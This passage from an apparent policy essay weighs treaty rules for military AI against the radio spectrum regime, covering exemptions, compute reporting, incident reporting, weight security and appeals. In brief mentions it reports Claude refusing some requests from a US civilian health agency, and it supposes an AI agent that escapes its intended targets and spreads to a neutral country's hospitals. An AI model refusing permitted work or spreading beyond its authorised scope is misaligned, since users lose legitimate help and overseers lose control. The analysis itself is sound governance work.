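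Chip ownership does not show how the chips are used, and Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers' frontier work. A count of chips would therefore be a poor substitute for notification of each large training run.

Rules with a narrow defence exclusion would probably cover most frontier training in the countries that joined, perhaps more than four-fifths of it. They would also affect armies indirectly, because the Pentagon gets its leading language models from companies. If the rules made a developer remove a dangerous ability from a model before release, a defence ministry's licensed copy would lack it too, unless the ministry restored it through further training. Defence ministries may therefore oppose strict limits on commercial training even after winning an exclusion for themselves.

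Further training by or for a ministry is a serious gap. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon sought an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". An army has legitimate reasons to want this, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is little use to a bomb disposal team. But tests of the civilian version would reveal less about how the military version behaves.

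The share of AI activity that would be covered today could also shrink if companies moved training into classified facilities to escape the rules. Inspectors would then lose an outside source of information about training runs. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use to train models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Rules could require both the developer and the cloud company to report a large run, and an inspector could compare the two reports. If a defence ministry trained a model in its own building, there would be no cloud company to file a second report.

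### What could replace the interference duty

A duty that still applied to defence AI would need to protect outsiders without giving a civilian body control over military operations, as the interference duty does for radio.

The nearest equivalent is a duty to prevent harm across borders. An army uses a targeting system to harm its enemy, so the duty could sensibly protect only countries outside the conflict. Suppose an army releases an AI agent to disable an enemy's railway computers, and the agent spreads to hospitals in a neutral country. The duty would have required the army to limit where the agent could go and to keep a way of stopping it.

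General international law already offers some support. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Albania was liable because it must have known about the mines that damaged two British warships off its coast, yet gave no warning. An AI duty would have to go further and require precautions, because an army may not know that its agent has escaped until the damage is done. The neutral country would still have to prove where the agent came from.

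Incident reporting would help with problems that no victim could trace. The main difficulty is deciding what to report. The AI Incident Database counted 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 a year earlier, according to AI News. A monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone because it collects reports automatically and more widely. Neither is likely to contain much about failures on classified networks.

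A missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, shows how much the wording of a reporting duty would matter. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the strike killed over 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary American assessment found that maps did not show that the building had become a school, and that it had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The United States could leave this strike out if states had to report only incidents that AI caused, but not if they had to report serious civilian harm whenever AI had helped to select the target.

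Defence ministries would object that a report might reveal a weakness to the enemy or serve as an admission of guilt. A delayed, confidential report could meet much of this objection. It might say only that a system had relied on outdated maps and that operators had failed to notice. That would be enough to warn other armies with similar software.

Armed forces would probably find it easiest to accept a duty to secure model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights of a dangerous military model can run it without the army's safeguards. The army already wants to prevent this, and a duty to do so would not restrict its operations. The supplier cannot secure the weights alone if, like Anthropic, it has no access to a model after delivery.

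The security duty would achieve less when an army had adapted a public model. Stanford HAI found that unrestricted open weights, which anyone may download and change, were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025. Securing the army's copy of such a model would protect nobody, though the army's own additions might still be worth protecting. Better security also would not stop an army from misusing the model.

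Weight security is therefore the best candidate for a duty without exceptions, but it cannot replace the other two, because a treaty with only that duty would do more to protect the army's model weights than to protect the neighbours.

### Why radio is easier to supervise

The Baltic states could trace Russia's jamming from abroad, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. Radio measurements do not always settle disputes, however, and Britain and China still disagree about the source of interference to BBC broadcasts. An AI agent that attacks foreign computers can also leave traces for investigators to follow, but these are usually easier to disguise than a transmitter's location because the attacker can route its work through computers in several countries.

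Radio harm also tends to appear quickly. A pilot whose navigation receiver fails knows within moments that something is wrong. But an AI model with a dangerous flaw may sit unused for months after training, and by then the developer may have copied it to many places. There are exceptions on both sides. A pilot may not notice spoofing, and a false satellite filing can hold up a rival for years without causing any interference. When an AI-guided weapon hits the wrong building, everyone nearby knows at once, but they cannot tell whether the model, the data or the officer was at fault.

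The biggest difference between radio and AI is probably that states want the recognition that comes with an entry in the Master Register. An army gains nothing similar by registering a model, since the model works just as well if other countries don't know about it. Radio registration has the same weakness with jammers, because they don't need the protection that registration offers.

Governments could reward states for registering AI. Stanford HAI notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Exporting countries could agree to supply advanced chips only to data centres that their owners had registered, including military ones. Losing access to new chips would then hurt a state much as losing a satellite entry does. This would work poorly against the countries that control the supply, because they would be unlikely to deny chips to their own armed forces. It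 would also push rivals to build their own chip factories.

### Drafting choices and their costs

The wording of an exclusion would matter more for AI rules than for radio rules, because AI rules would have less natural leverage. Drafters could start from Resolution 216 but should not copy all of it.

AI rules should keep the requirement that a state explicitly invoke its exemption, but make it do so before a training run begins. Under the radio rules, a state can wait until somebody questions its filing, but by then an AI training run may have finished. Ministries would object that advance declarations give other states a list of what a country considers important to its defence. A state could meet this objection by declaring the amount of computing power it was exempting without describing the model. The main drawback is that its rivals would still learn the scale of its military AI effort.

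Separating civilian and military systems would make those declarations easier to check. Resolution 216 only invites states to separate their frequency assignments, but an AI treaty could require separate copies of a model and separate groups of chips. The industry is already partly doing this. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps its data within its own environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data.

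Armies would object that separation is slow and wasteful. They could no longer borrow idle civilian chips in an emergency, and Pentagon officials have said that installing a new model on classified networks takes a lot of work. Some agencies would fit neither group. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian body, and Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access. A treaty should allow such special civilian versions without classifying them as military.

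A state should also lose the exemption for any civilian use, as it does for a radio frequency under Resolution 216. If the whole model lost the exemption, a ministry could expose a secret system to inspection by letting a flood relief team use it for an afternoon. Ministries would then refuse to share useful tools. It would be better to apply the ordinary rules only to the civilian copy and its users, with a temporary exception for emergencies. The drawback is that inspectors would examine a copy that might differ from the one the army kept.

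When someone questions a state's exemption, the state needs a way to answer confidentially, which the ITU's Board does not offer. An AI body could use a small group of examiners with security clearance, working under rules like the managed access rules that protect military sites during chemical weapons inspections. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and examiners could read a summary of those tests, which may be useful evidence.

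The examiners would be expensive to vet and could leak secrets, and states would object to rivals' nationals among them. Each state could choose examiners from an agreed list, though it would pick the most sympathetic ones. The treaty should also specify what happens if a state refuses to answer. The Corfu Channel judgment can be cited both for and against drawing conclusions from a refusal. The court let Britain rely more heavily on indirect evidence because Albania alone controlled its territory, but it did not count Britain's refusal to produce secret naval orders against Britain. An express rule that examiners may draw conclusions from silence would remove the doubt.

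Drafters could also leave out the phrase "so far as possible". Removing it from every duty in an AI clause would probably do more harm than good, because military powers would stay out of the treaty or break it in the first emergency. Commanders would say that they cannot promise in advance to put a civilian rule above the survival of their forces. That is a fair objection to an absolute ban on cross-border harm, but a much weaker one to duties to secure model weights and report confidentially, which don't interfere with a battle. Drafters could make these two duties firm and replace the phrase elsewhere with specific limits, much as Israel accepted a fifteen-minute limit on its jamming.

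The last choice is whether a decision against a state takes effect while the state appeals. An appeal under Resolution 216 can suspend a decision for about four years. Stanford HAI reports that leading models have taken more than 100 days to train. A developer could complete about fourteen 100-day training runs, one after another, before the state's appeal ended.

But if decisions applied immediately, a mistaken one could do permanent damage. If a state had to open a secret project to inspectors, winning later would not make the project secret again. Ministries would say that no civilian body should take that risk during a war, and national courts might sympathise. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's control over how it obtained AI in wartime than to one company's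 financial losses.

A treaty could require a state to take only steps it can undo while its appeal is pending. The state would have to pause the disputed training run and preserve its records, but it would not have to disclose anything secret. A panel would decide within sixty days. The state would still lose up to two months to a rival that might not be pausing, and that could be reason enough for the most advanced military powers to reject the clause.
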